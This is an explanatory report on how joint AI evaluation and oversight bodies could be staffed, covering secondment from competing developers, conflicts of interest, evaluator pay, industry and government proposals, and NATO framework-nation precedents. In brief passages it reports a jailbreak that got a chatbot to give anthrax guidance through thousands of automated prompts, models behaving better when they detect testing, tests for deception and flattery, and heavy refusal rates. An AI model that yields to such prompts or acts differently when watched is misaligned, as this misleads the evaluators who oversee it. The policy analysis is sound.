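# Staffing joint AI evaluation and oversight bodies with people from competing developers

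## What is a joint AI evaluation body, and why would it borrow staff from developers?

A joint AI evaluation body is an organisation that tests or oversees advanced artificial intelligence on behalf of several companies or countries. These systems come from frontier developers, which train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the usual examples, but the group changes as models improve, so a joint body needs a rule for deciding which companies count as frontier developers. In July 2026, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, proposed such a rule in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. A US standards body would set thresholds on a group of benchmarks (standard tests with comparable scores), update them regularly, and treat any organisation whose model crossed them as a "Frontier Lab".

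Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hope to launch their own body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by early 2027 (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). For now, organisations that serve a single government or no government do much of the outside testing. Two of the most prominent are the AI Security Institute, which is part of the UK government, and METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Neither is strictly a joint body, but both do the work that one would do and compete for the same people.

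Developers also test their own models. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (the institute has since been renamed) argued for adding outsiders on the grounds that companies' own safety research has no common standard of quality or consistency. Some tests also touch on national security and need sensitive knowledge that only governments hold.

People often confuse evaluation with oversight. Evaluation is structured testing of what an AI system can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards work. Researchers typically give the system a series of questions or scenarios and analyse its responses, as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* explains. Oversight adds a judgement on the developer's conduct and some way to give that judgement consequences. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* states that METR never meant to claim that it had audited anything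 or provided meaningful oversight. The AI Security Institute has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested but has no regulatory power, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The Hassabis plan would start with evaluation, with developers voluntarily sharing models up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had been shown to work, the plan would add oversight by requiring developers to pass them before deploying a frontier model in the US.

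### One evaluation from start to finish

SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do in biology, examined OpenAI's Astra model before its public release. The two had agreed on five business days, but NPR reports that SecureBio got four and narrowed the scope of its assessment. SecureBio disclosed these conditions publicly. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. The 30 calendar days in the Hassabis plan contain about 21 business days, which would be just enough if developers gave all of them. OpenAI kept the decision on whether to release the model, as every developer does under present arrangements.

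Evaluating a model submitted by a developer involves at least five jobs: designing the tests, running them, maintaining the infrastructure, interpreting the results, and publishing them in a report.

Designing tests takes knowledge of the subject, such as biology or computer security, and an understanding of how developers train their models. A model trained on a test, or on something close to it, can score well without having the ability the test is meant to measure. Hassabis would therefore have the standards body write its first tests in consultation with the developers, and later build its own and keep those secret from them.

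Running the tests is skilled work as well. The New York Times watched four experts at the AI Security Institute try to get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax. The chatbot refused at first, but eventually gave them what they asked for after they used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts. A less persistent team would have recorded the refusal and overstated the model's safety.

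Infrastructure means computing power, testing software and security. The AI Security Institute has priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of British public computing, according to its *About* page. METR makes heavy use of free model access from the companies. Security matters because an evaluator may have access to unreleased systems. Attackers stole one of METR's access keys earlier in 2026, according to METR's *Updates*. The key was for public models, and METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive.

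Judgement may be the hardest of the five. Alex Mallen of the nonprofit Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to draw conclusions from test results about any other setting. Models can also increasingly detect when they are being tested, and may behave better as a result. Someone also has to decide how much to publish. The reports that companies release with new models can give little detail about methods, and the AI Security Institute shares much of its research only with certain agencies and companies.

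A joint body could probably hire infrastructure engineers and report editors in the ordinary job market. To design and run evaluations and judge the results, it would want people who have recently worked on frontier models, and most of them already have jobs.

### Three ways to find the people

One way to set up a joint body is around a framework organisation, a single participant that supplies the headquarters, support and core staff while the others fill agreed posts. The term adapts NATO's "framework nation", a country that provides the core of a multinational force. In AI, the framework organisation could be a government institute or one of the companies. Either way, the body starts with a working team and one set of tools, but it also takes on the lead participant's habits and interests. If that participant is a developer, its competitors have to let its staff run the tests on their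 models.

In a secondment, a developer lends an employee, the secondee, to the joint body for a fixed period. The developer remains the legal employer and expects the secondee to return. For example, a Google engineer might spend a year testing models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, then go back to building Google's next model. The joint body gets someone with current knowledge, and the secondee doesn't have to resign or take a pay cut. The arrangement is awkward because the engineer judges both Google and its rivals, and reads the rivals' confidential material, while expecting to return to Google.

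With individual recruitment, people leave their employer to work directly for the joint body. The AI Security Institute recruits this way. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, used to lead the governance team at OpenAI, and its chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, also came from OpenAI. Recruits no longer draw a salary from the developer, but they may keep shares in it and friends there. Their inside knowledge also goes out of date, because someone who left a developer in 2022 has not seen from the inside how it builds models in 2026.

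The routes can mix. A framework organisation might recruit its core staff individually and fill the remaining posts with secondees.

Secondees are easy to confuse with embedded evaluators, who have had more attention in 2026. An embedded evaluator is an outside organisation's employee who works inside a developer to assess it. A secondee moves the other way, from a developer to the evaluation body, and the source of pay is reversed too. *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* (Irwin, 2026) reports that Anthropic announced an embedded-evaluator arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture in September, and that six METR staff were also to get employee-like access at Anthropic.

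| | Employer | Place of work | Whose models the person assesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's secondee | A developer | The joint body | Several developers', possibly the employer's own |
| Embedded evaluator | An outside evaluator | A developer | The host developer's |
| Individual recruit | The joint body | The joint body | Several developers' |

### The knowledge and the money are in the same place

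A joint body needs expertise and access, and developers have most of both. The AI Security Institute is among the best-funded evaluators in the world, yet The New York Times reports that its researchers are not told how the top models are trained. Developers' employees learn this about their own company's models through their daily work, but their shares, salaries and chances of promotion depend on how those models fare.

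The sums can be very large. Ian Hogarth, the investor who chairs the institute, had backed Anthropic early and sold his stake after joining to avoid a conflict of interest. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and by May 2026 its valuation looked likely to reach $900 billion. A secondee who kept such shares would have a direct financial interest in what the joint body reported about the company, and a less direct one in what it reported about competitors.

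Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British systems assurance consultancy Adelard who has worked on nuclear safety and on AI evaluations for the British government, doubts that there are enough experts with no ties to developers to staff a joint body. Bloomfield told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have careers that crossed with those of the people they assess. METR, for example, has disclosed that it works out of a shared research centre that also hosts some AI company staff, and that some of the people on one of its evaluation projects had close personal relationships with company employees. It has since adopted a conflict-of-interest policy that weighs required skills against potential bias.

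An evaluation body that employs its staff independently still depends on developers. METR takes no funding from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. But it needs access to their unreleased models and uses free tokens they provide, and it has acknowledged that both give it a reason to stay on cordial terms with them. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the nonprofit AI Futures Project, went further, telling NPR that the companies have all the bargaining power and can almost dictate terms. If Kokotajlo is right, an evaluator whose staff have no ties to developers can still be given only four days of access to a model.

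Outside evaluators also have a conflict of interest, since they want developers to invite them back, and this weakens the case against secondees a little. But their conflict is milder than that of an evaluator whose salary comes from the company under test. Secondees also contribute only expertise. Someone on loan from OpenAI cannot give the body access to Google's models, which requires an agreement with Google or a law.

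### What evaluators earn, and how few there are

Pay is the most obvious reason to borrow people instead of hiring them. Staff at the AI Security Institute below senior leadership can earn up to £145,000 a year (about $195,000), and The New York Times reports that many of them turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies to work there. *AI Talent Wars a Wildcard for Founders & Investors as Valuations Soar* (Renbarger and Weber, 2026) reported in January 2026, citing well-placed sources, that even leading application companies, which build products on top of AI models, were making eight-figure offers. One of them, the coding company Cursor, reportedly won over an intern with $20 million. These extreme offers include more than salary, so they overstate the gap for a typical engineer, but no government pay scale is going to close it.

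METR, as a nonprofit, has more freedom to raise pay and has used it. An undated METR job posting, which from its contents seems to date from about late 2023, offered $158,000 to $276,000. By mid-2026 the top of the range had risen to $503,000, more than two and a half times the British ceiling, and METR now promises on its *Careers* page that base salaries will be competitive with those of the top AI companies. But a nonprofit has no shares to offer on top of salary. The companies' pay has also been climbing for much longer. *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay* puts top compensation at as much as $500,000 in 2017, so METR's highest offer in 2026 roughly matches what the best-paid engineers were getting nine years earlier.

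The higher salaries have not solved METR's hiring problem. In the summer of 2026, Barnes told Business Insider that METR was limited by talent rather than money, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* METR then had about 35 employees. 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese account of the same interview, adds that Barnes would ideally make the team many times larger and could raise the funds to do it. In August, METR announced that it had secured around $71 million in commitments in six months, or about $2 million for each employee it had at the time of the interview.

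METR's experience suggests that there are too few qualified people for a joint body to recruit everyone it needs, even with the substantial industry funding that Hassabis suggested to attract top talent. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Irwin that very few people can answer the technical questions and the related ones about how companies govern themselves. Training more may take longer than many expect. Secondment does not increase the number of qualified people, but it gives a joint body access to those who work for developers and do not want to leave.

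Demand for AI evaluation is growing fast. A bill before the Massachusetts legislature would require annual compliance audits of AI companies and independent evaluations of catastrophic risk roughly every four months. At the federal level, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to hire an external auditor to monitor model safety by December 31, 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The field that has to do this work consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide.

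As of December 2026, there is no public record of an AI evaluation body with most of its staff seconded from several developers. The AI Security Institute and METR both hire their own people, and the evaluators embedded at Anthropic come from outside the company. There may be individual secondees, but evaluators do not usually publish the terms on which each person works. Nobody has yet tried the full arrangement in AI, so evidence on how it works has to come from other industries.

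## Which joint bodies have developers built or proposed, and who works in them?

Developers already have one joint organisation, the Frontier Model Forum, but it doesn't test their models. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. In July 2026, xAI was the only major frontier developer outside it, according to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*.

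The forum is a nonprofit with a small staff, and in practice it is closer to a trade association than to an evaluator. Member companies fund it, and their representatives sit on its board. Its first executive director, Chris Meserole, came from the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. Much of the technical knowledge comes from members' employees, who keep their regular jobs while attending workshops and contributing to papers that the forum publishes in its own name. A Google engineer who takes part still takes instructions from Google and has no authority over an OpenAI model.

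### The 2025 exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic

In the summer of 2025, two of the forum's members tested each other's models. Anthropic's staff tested four OpenAI models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini), and OpenAI's staff tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company gave the other API access and relaxed some safeguards that would have interfered with the tests. The testers mostly looked for bad behaviour, such as deception, flattery and willingness to help with misuse. The two companies published separate reports on the same day in August.

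The tests found problems in both companies' models. In OpenAI's tests for invented facts, the Claude models refused up to 70% of the questions, while o3 and o4-mini answered more of them and got more wrong. Anthropic found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing than its own models to help simulated users with harmful requests. So a competitor's employees can find problems and publish them. OpenAI warned that exact comparisons would be unfair, because each company had different access to the two sets of models and knew its own much better.

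This exchange had no joint body. Each company employed, paid and directed its own testers and decided what to publish. There was no agreed set of tests, and nobody could have settled a dispute about a result. Either company could also have walked away. Soon after the tests, Anthropic cut off a different OpenAI team's access to Claude, alleging that OpenAI had broken terms of service that forbid using Claude to build competing products. OpenAI's co-founder Wojciech Zaremba said the dispute was unrelated to the exchange, but a similar dispute could easily end a future exchange.

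Exchanges also require many more assessments as more developers take part. Two developers need only two, but the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) counts roughly five frontier developers, and they would need 20 per round of models if each tested the other four. A joint body would need five. In an exchange, each tester also knows that the other side is writing a report about the tester's own employer, an incentive that a joint body would remove. It might keep both sides honest or make them lenient, and we can't tell which from one round between two companies.

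### Hassabis's standards body

Hassabis's July 2026 proposal would create a permanent US body for this work. The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) reports that Hassabis stopped running Google's AI efforts in August, now chairs DeepMind, and plans to spend more time on policy.

Hassabis suggested two possible forms, a public-private partnership under federal oversight or a self-regulatory organisation. An industry funds a self-regulatory organisation to set and enforce the industry's rules, sometimes under government supervision. The essay's example is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices US stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

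Industry would provide most of the money, which would pay for computing power as well as salaries. Hassabis did not propose a way to divide the cost. This matters a good deal for independence, because a developer has far more leverage over a body when it can cancel its contribution after a bad report than when it must pay a levy.

The board proposed in the essay would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI (models that anyone can download and modify). In an interview for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, Hassabis added that independent members would hold a majority. They would include winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. The other members would come from industry, government and the open-source community.

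Hassabis wants world-class technical talent but doesn't say where it should come from or who should employ it. The plan implies at least four groups of workers:

- the body's own technical staff, paid mostly with industry money
- staff of federal agencies and the US National Labs (government research laboratories), for tests that touch on national security
- outside auditors, who would help with assessments and develop new tests
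- developers' employees, whom the body would consult on its first tests

The first group would probably be individual recruits. A body needs a large salary budget mainly if it plans to hire people away from developers, since a secondee's employer can keep paying them. But the plan doesn't rule out secondments, and Hassabis hoped to open the body within months, which would make them tempting.

The work would also get harder over time. Assessments would cover cybersecurity, biological threats, deception and attempts to get round safeguards, and the body would update its tests perhaps every quarter. Once it stopped consulting developers and began writing secret tests, it would need its own people who knew how the newest models worked. Hassabis also raised the possibility that the body would coordinate a slowdown among frontier developers. A secondee who took part in that would help decide whether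 their own employer and its competitors had to slow down.

The essay sets no date for the move from voluntary to mandatory reviews and does not specify who would decide when the tests are good enough. Developers would be under some pressure to publish model cards, which are technical summaries of their own models, but the plan has no rule on whether the body could publish its findings over a developer's objection.

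### Amodei's preference for a federal agency

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants the government to hold the final authority. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, he proposed an agency modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, Amodei's agency could block models from its first day, while Hassabis's body would begin with voluntary reviews.

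A federal agency could oversee AI models without employing the testers. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes Amodei's plan for qualified third parties to carry out mandatory tests in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could make the other dangers worse. The agency could then block or withdraw a model. It would need enough experts to understand the results and defend a decision, but far fewer than if it ran every test itself.

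Anthropic later wrote an early, private draft of a federal bill that would give the government much less room to act. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), outside evaluators would register with the Department of Commerce, review each developer regularly, and report certain imminent risks to the department within 72 hours. To stop a model, the department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington that it posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or the model escaping its developer's control.

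Amodei's latest essay, from November 30, is closer to the original plan. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), government agencies or licensed independent organisations would review models, and a regulator could ban the release of a dangerous one. The essay also calls for evaluators embedded in the companies.

OpenAI has proposed requiring the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's existing testing centre, to evaluate models before release. CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that the requirement therefore depends on CAISI's staffing, because an understaffed centre would miss its deadlines and the models would be released anyway. OpenAI also assumes that a new industry of private assessors will emerge,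 whereas the institute thinks government assessors could be faster and more independent while there are so few developers to cover.

In May 2026, the government signed agreements for CAISI to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). But the Trump administration had trouble keeping anyone in charge of the centre. It replaced its first choice, Colin Burns, because he had once worked for Anthropic, according to Kahn's *A FINRA for AI?* (2026). The next director, Chris Fall, resigned after about three months. If having worked for one developer is enough to disqualify a candidate, a government body loses many of the people who know the most about frontier models.

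### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic first wanted a body with federal oversight. The White House considered one and drafted an executive order, but it stalled. Stan attributes this to a lack of support inside the administration. 李's Chinese summary of The Information's reporting, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, blames public opposition from Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. Both explanations could be true. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government got more involved.

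The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the three companies had discussed such a body before Amodei called for coordination on September 12. OpenAI confirmed the work publicly three days later. On September 24, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* described a plan to go ahead without government oversight. The planned authority's name, shortened to SAFA, is still provisional.

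A working group is designing SAFA. Press accounts don't identify its members or their employers, but the group presumably includes staff from the three companies behind the effort. If so, developers' employees are already making decisions about a body that will set standards for those developers, without being on loan to it.

李 lists four planned jobs for SAFA:

- supporting tests by third parties before a model's release
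- setting rules for how developers report safety and security incidents
- working out how developers should carry out the safety promises they have already made
- certifying independent auditors

The working group is still discussing whether SAFA should test models itself. Some members doubt that CAISI has the resources for increasingly complex tests and want to add to its work, but the group has not settled how the two bodies would divide the work. This is the biggest open question for staffing, because an office that certifies auditors could need only a fairly small professional staff, while one that tests every frontier model needs the scarce specialists that METR has struggled to hire.

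The companies have approached Sriram Krishnan, a former AI policy adviser in the Trump White House, to be chief executive, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). They have also contacted Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under President Biden. Others under discussion for the top posts include former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice and investor David Friedberg. None of the four is known mainly for evaluating AI models, which suggests that the companies want someone who can deal with Washington and will leave technical judgement to others.

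Beth Barnes of METR and the researcher Paul Christiano are candidates for scientific adviser. Both have the technical background, but each would have a conflict of interest. SAFA would certify auditors, and METR is an evaluator that might want certification. Christiano advises CAISI, whose work may overlap with SAFA's, and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. 李 cautions that nobody had formally approached some of the people on the list, and that some may no longer be under consideration.

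Meta has refused to take part in joint standards. ETV Bharat reports that Zuckerberg thinks each company should be responsible for the safety of its own products, with no public or private body governing the whole industry. The working group doesn't expect to cover Meta in the first round of assessments, though SAFA's standards could apply later if Meta's models crossed its thresholds. It is hard to see how SAFA would enforce them, since it would have no government behind it and the companies haven't said what enforcement powers it would have.

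As of early December 2026, there is no reliable public report that SAFA has launched or appointed anyone. The companies have not announced how many people it would employ, whether developers could lend it staff, or what recruits would have to do about shares in their old employers. It is unclear who would direct a tester from Google during an assessment of an OpenAI model, or whether SAFA could publish a finding that a member objected to. There is still time to settle these questions before an early 2027 launch, but specialists rarely change jobs at a few weeks' notice, so an authority that opened on schedule would probably have to borrow staff or leave the testing to others at first.

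### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On September 29, 2026, while SAFA was still a plan, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a separate commitment, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

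Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes the four layers of control that the signatories agreed to. Each company monitors its models during training and deployment, and an internal team checks that the monitoring works. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from the internal team and the external assessor and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

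The outsider's job under the accord is therefore to check a company's controls, not to test its models. An auditor could confirm that a developer had followed its procedure for biological risks without testing how the model answers questions about anthrax. In December the White House described the task more broadly, as monitoring model safety. The companies also aim to have their board committees meet by January 31, 2027, to review compliance, according to Reuters.

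The accord creates no joint body. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that there is no common auditor or single test method, so Google and OpenAI could hire different firms to check different things and get reports that nobody could compare. The signatories did agree to meet regularly to develop shared standards, and Zuckerberg called the accord a starting point for industry-wide standards, despite Meta's objection to joint ones. The agreement is not legally enforceable, though Trump told reporters that it was morally binding.

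The table sets these arrangements side by side, with Anthropic's draft bill as the most detailed version of the government route.

| | Who employs the staff | Who pays | Who directs the work | Who may publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | The forum; members' employees contribute | Member companies | A board of members' representatives | The forum |
| 2025 exchange | OpenAI and Anthropic, each its own testers | Each company | Each company | Each company, separately |
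| Hassabis's standards body | Probably the body itself, with help from government laboratories and auditors | Mostly industry | A board with an independent majority | Not specified |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Outside evaluators | Not public | Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department | Developers publish reports; evaluators alert the department to imminent risks |
| SAFA | Undecided | Presumably the founding companies | Undecided | Undecided |
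| White House Accord | An auditor or evaluator that each company hires | Each company | Each company arranges its own audit | No public report required; findings go to the board committee |

### Objections to self-regulation, and FINRA's record

Critics of these plans have cited FINRA's record. Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused it of favouring the brokerages that fund it over the investors it is supposed to protect, Kahn reports. Whistleblowers have accused it of doing little about problem brokers at major firms. Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, has said that its fines are too low and that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine than to comply.

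The most specific evidence comes from SLCG Economic Consulting. In the first year that FINRA could label high-risk brokerages "restricted", it labeled none. Using public records of client complaints, regulatory events and ties to expelled firms, SLCG found at least 13 that it thought deserved the label. SLCG isn't neutral, because it advises law firms that bring or defend securities cases, and FINRA may have had information that the public records lack, but a gap of at least 13 firms is hard to explain by those factors.

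Hassabis's independent majority may not be enough to answer the charge of favouritism. FINRA's board already has more public members than industry members, and the complaints have continued. FINRA also hires its own examiners rather than borrowing them from brokerages. If FINRA's critics are right, a joint AI body could hire all its own staff and still go easy on the companies that fund it.

SAFA, as the companies now describe it, would also lack two of FINRA's main strengths, compulsory membership and government supervision. Brokerages that deal with the public generally have to join FINRA, and the SEC supervises it. The federal version of the AI plan would have kept the SEC's supervision. Without either strength, SAFA may work less well than FINRA's record suggests.

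Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning pioneer who runs research at the AI safety nonprofit LawZero, understands the practical case for starting with voluntary reviews but wants a precise plan for making them mandatory, Kahn reports. Bengio also wants independent audits of whether companies meet the standards. Hassabis's plan partly meets the first request because it includes a mandatory stage, but it has no timetable, so the reviews could stay voluntary for years. David Robinson, who recently left OpenAI's safety team, made a similar complaint about the White House accord, calling it no substitute for hard law. He said the time between model generations is now measured in weeks, according to Emirates 24/7's *AI founders cheer Trump’s calls for the industry to police itself*.

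Smaller developers worry about being shut out. Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Gomez accepts that AI needs rules but objects to who is writing them. Axios points out that large companies already have the lawyers, security teams and technical staff to handle a complicated certification process, while a startup may not. Hassabis replies that models below the frontier would be exempt and that any organisation could qualify as a frontier developer by building a good enough model. The exemption would spare small startups the cost of testing, but it doesn't address Gomez's complaint, because today's frontier companies would still have shaped the rules before others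 joined them, and their secondees would give them a role in applying the rules too.

Some officials would rather companies had no role in setting standards. In November 2026 a report for California's governor, Gavin Newsom, recommended that the state set baseline standards and require independent testing throughout a model's training and use, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). California has also passed laws creating a framework for independent verification organisations and a register of AI auditors, with standards for their independence. A Council on Foreign Relations plan would instead separate the functions of a joint body.

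Supporters of self-regulation mostly argue that the alternatives are worse or unavailable. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, has generally opposed technology regulation but thought Hassabis's idea had merit and preferred it to direct government control of frontier AI. Kahn doubts that FINRA is the best model but suspects that nothing stronger can get past the current administration. The turnover at CAISI gives this argument some support, since a government body that can't keep a director will struggle to keep up with frontier models. But the argument depends on conditions in 2026, and it would weaken if Congress gave a public agency the money and legal power to hire the people it needs.

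## How can one organisation supply the core of a joint body while others add staff?

Since 1992, NATO has built army headquarters around framework nations, which supply the core while other countries fill agreed posts. NATO's *Rapid Deployable Corps* (2022) lists nine such headquarters, each able to command up to 60,000 soldiers. Each has between one and five framework nations.

### One framework nation: the Allied Rapid Reaction Corps

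Britain is the only framework nation of the Allied Rapid Reaction Corps (ARRC). The corps' headquarters in Gloucestershire has more than 400 permanent staff, according to the British Army's *Allied Rapid Reaction Corps*. In March 2025 a defence minister, Luke Pollard, told Parliament that over 60% of the staff were British and that 21 nations contributed people (Parallel Parliament, *NATO Rapid Reaction Corps*, 2025). An ARRC fact sheet (2010) gave the British share as 60% when there were only 14 partner nations. Britain's share has barely changed as more countries have joined, and the average partner now has about eight posts.

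Ministru kabinets' *Par Latvijas dalību Sabiedroto ātrās reaģēšanas korpusa štābā* (2014) contains the agreement behind the Allied Rapid Reaction Corps headquarters, published when Latvia joined. Britain provides the command, communications, administration and logistics, and pays for the buildings, guards, office equipment and computer systems. The other countries pay the people they send and divide certain shared costs according to how many officers' posts they hold. Leaving a post empty doesn't reduce a country's bill. That rule would suit an AI body, because a developer that promised six testers and sent two would still owe its full share of the common costs.

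The headquarters writes a description of each job, the participating countries approve it, and the country that holds the post has to find someone who fits the description. Adding or removing posts, or moving a senior post from one country to another, normally takes 12 months' notice. Countries are also supposed to leave their people in place until trained replacements arrive.

Each country keeps some control over its own staff. A senior officer from that country handles their discipline, and they need their government's permission to go on an operation. If a government refuses, the others meet to decide who should replace its staff. An AI body would have the same problem if a developer refused to let its employee work on a particular evaluation.

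A committee of all the participants meets at least once a year to review the agreement. Its decisions have to be unanimous, and each country has one vote, even if it supplies only a handful of officers. But Britain runs the headquarters for the rest of the year.

### Several framework nations: Multinational Corps Northeast

Denmark, Germany and Poland jointly supply the core of Multinational Corps Northeast in Szczecin, Poland. The Bundeswehr's *Multinational Corps Northeast* reports staff from 19 other nations but doesn't give each nation's share.

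Under the founding treaty, Dziennik Ustaw's *Konwencja między Rządem Rzeczypospolitej Polskiej, Rządem Królestwa Danii i Rządem Republiki Federalnej* (1998), the three countries split a common budget equally and jointly own whatever it buys. Their national audit offices take turns checking the accounts each year, but each office can demand at any time the files it needs to audit its own country's contribution.

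The three countries also share the posts of commander, deputy commander and chief of staff. These posts rotate every three years, according to Sokołowski (2016) in *Wielonarodowy Korpus Północno-Wschodni w Szczecinie w systemie bezpieczeństwa europejskiego oraz stosunkach polsko-niemieckich*. The first commander, in 1999, was Danish, with a Polish deputy and a German chief of staff. By 2009 the commander was Polish and the deputy Danish, according to a leaflet from Multinational Corps Northeast.

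In practice the turns have been uneven. Denmark has held the command only once, until 2001, and Poland and Germany have alternated since, even though Denmark pays an equal share of the common budget. But the other top posts carry some influence. The chief of staff directs the staff's daily work and passes on the commander's decisions, which in an AI body would probably mean assigning testers and managing drafts.

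Only the three founding countries sit on the committee that supervises the corps, although other nations also supply staff. Smaller AI developers might well object to the same arrangement, given Aidan Gomez's complaint that the leading American companies are writing the rules for everyone else.

### Which organisation could play this role in AI?

The ARRC is good evidence that this way of staffing can last for decades, but it provides little evidence about whether staff would be impartial towards their host. As a NATO headquarters, it plans and commands operations and doesn't have to judge whether the British army is safe, whereas an AI evaluation body would judge its own members' products.

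The host could be a developer, a government institute, a nonprofit evaluator or an international organisation. The table shows who would probably control the main parts of the work unless the founding agreement assigned them to someone else.

| Framework organisation | Computers | Security | Hiring of core staff | Final report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The developer, on its own machines | The developer's security team | The developer, at industry pay | The developer's managers |
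| Government institute | The government, on public or rented machines | Government security officials | The institute, within public pay limits | The institute's head or a minister |
| Nonprofit evaluator | The nonprofit, on rented machines and with access that developers grant | The nonprofit's own small team | The nonprofit, limited by its funds | The nonprofit, within the terms of its access |
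| International organisation | Its secretariat, on machines that members lend or it rents | Its secretariat, with national officials for secret material | Its secretariat, under its own staff rules | Its secretariat, perhaps after member governments review it |

As the host, a developer could start fastest, because it already has the computers, the security staff and people who have tested frontier models. It would also be the hardest host for competitors to accept, because their confidential results would be stored on its machines and its managers would make the final decisions on reports about both its own products and theirs.

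Britain's AI Security Institute has testers and public computing, and can handle secret material, but its pay ceiling would make it hard to recruit a large core staff. A foreign developer might also suspect the host government of favouring domestic companies. Politics can disrupt the work, as the turnover of directors at CAISI has shown.

A nonprofit would be easier for competing companies and countries to accept, but today's nonprofits are small. If the core made up 60% of a 60-person body, it would need 36 people, and even METR's entire staff is only about 35.

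An international organisation such as the OECD, whose members are mostly rich democracies, would be harder to accuse of national bias. Its core staff would be international civil servants, who work for the organisation, not a government. But it would probably have to build a testing team from nothing, and would lose most of the speed that makes the framework model attractive.

### Secretariats for the AI institutes' network

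Governments faced part of this choice with the network of national AI safety institutes they launched in May 2024. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Before the network first met that November, *Safer together*, a paper by the think tank The Future Society, set out three options for running it. A secretariat would align research plans, help standardise evaluations, admit members and secure funding.

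- **Rotating secretariat:** members take turns, as in the G7. No country can dominate for long, but priorities shift and knowledge gets lost at each handover.
- **Permanent secretariat in one country:** the staff and their contacts stay in place, which makes long-term planning easier. Other members may think the host is setting the agenda.
- **Permanent secretariat in an international organisation:** the host brings credibility, legal immunity and a way to charge members according to the size of their economies. It may also be slow, pay less attention to frontier risks, and make it harder for companies to share models.

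The second option is the closest to a framework nation. Rotation would work for meetings and agendas but would work badly for testing, because a body can't move its secure computers and experienced engineers to a new country every year. The corps in Szczecin avoids this problem by rotating its leaders while keeping its headquarters in place. An AI body could do the same by appointing a director from a different member every three years and keeping a permanent technical staff.

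Members could also divide the work by subject. *Safer together* suggests that institutes specialise, which would reduce competition for scarce experts, but warns that relying on a partner for a critical area could be harmful if political relations broke down. NATO recently divided work between two headquarters by territory. In the summer of 2026, 1 German-Netherlands Corps took over responsibility for Estonia and Latvia from the corps in Szczecin, which kept Poland and Lithuania. One AI institute might similarly host biology tests and another cybersecurity tests, so that neither controlled everything.

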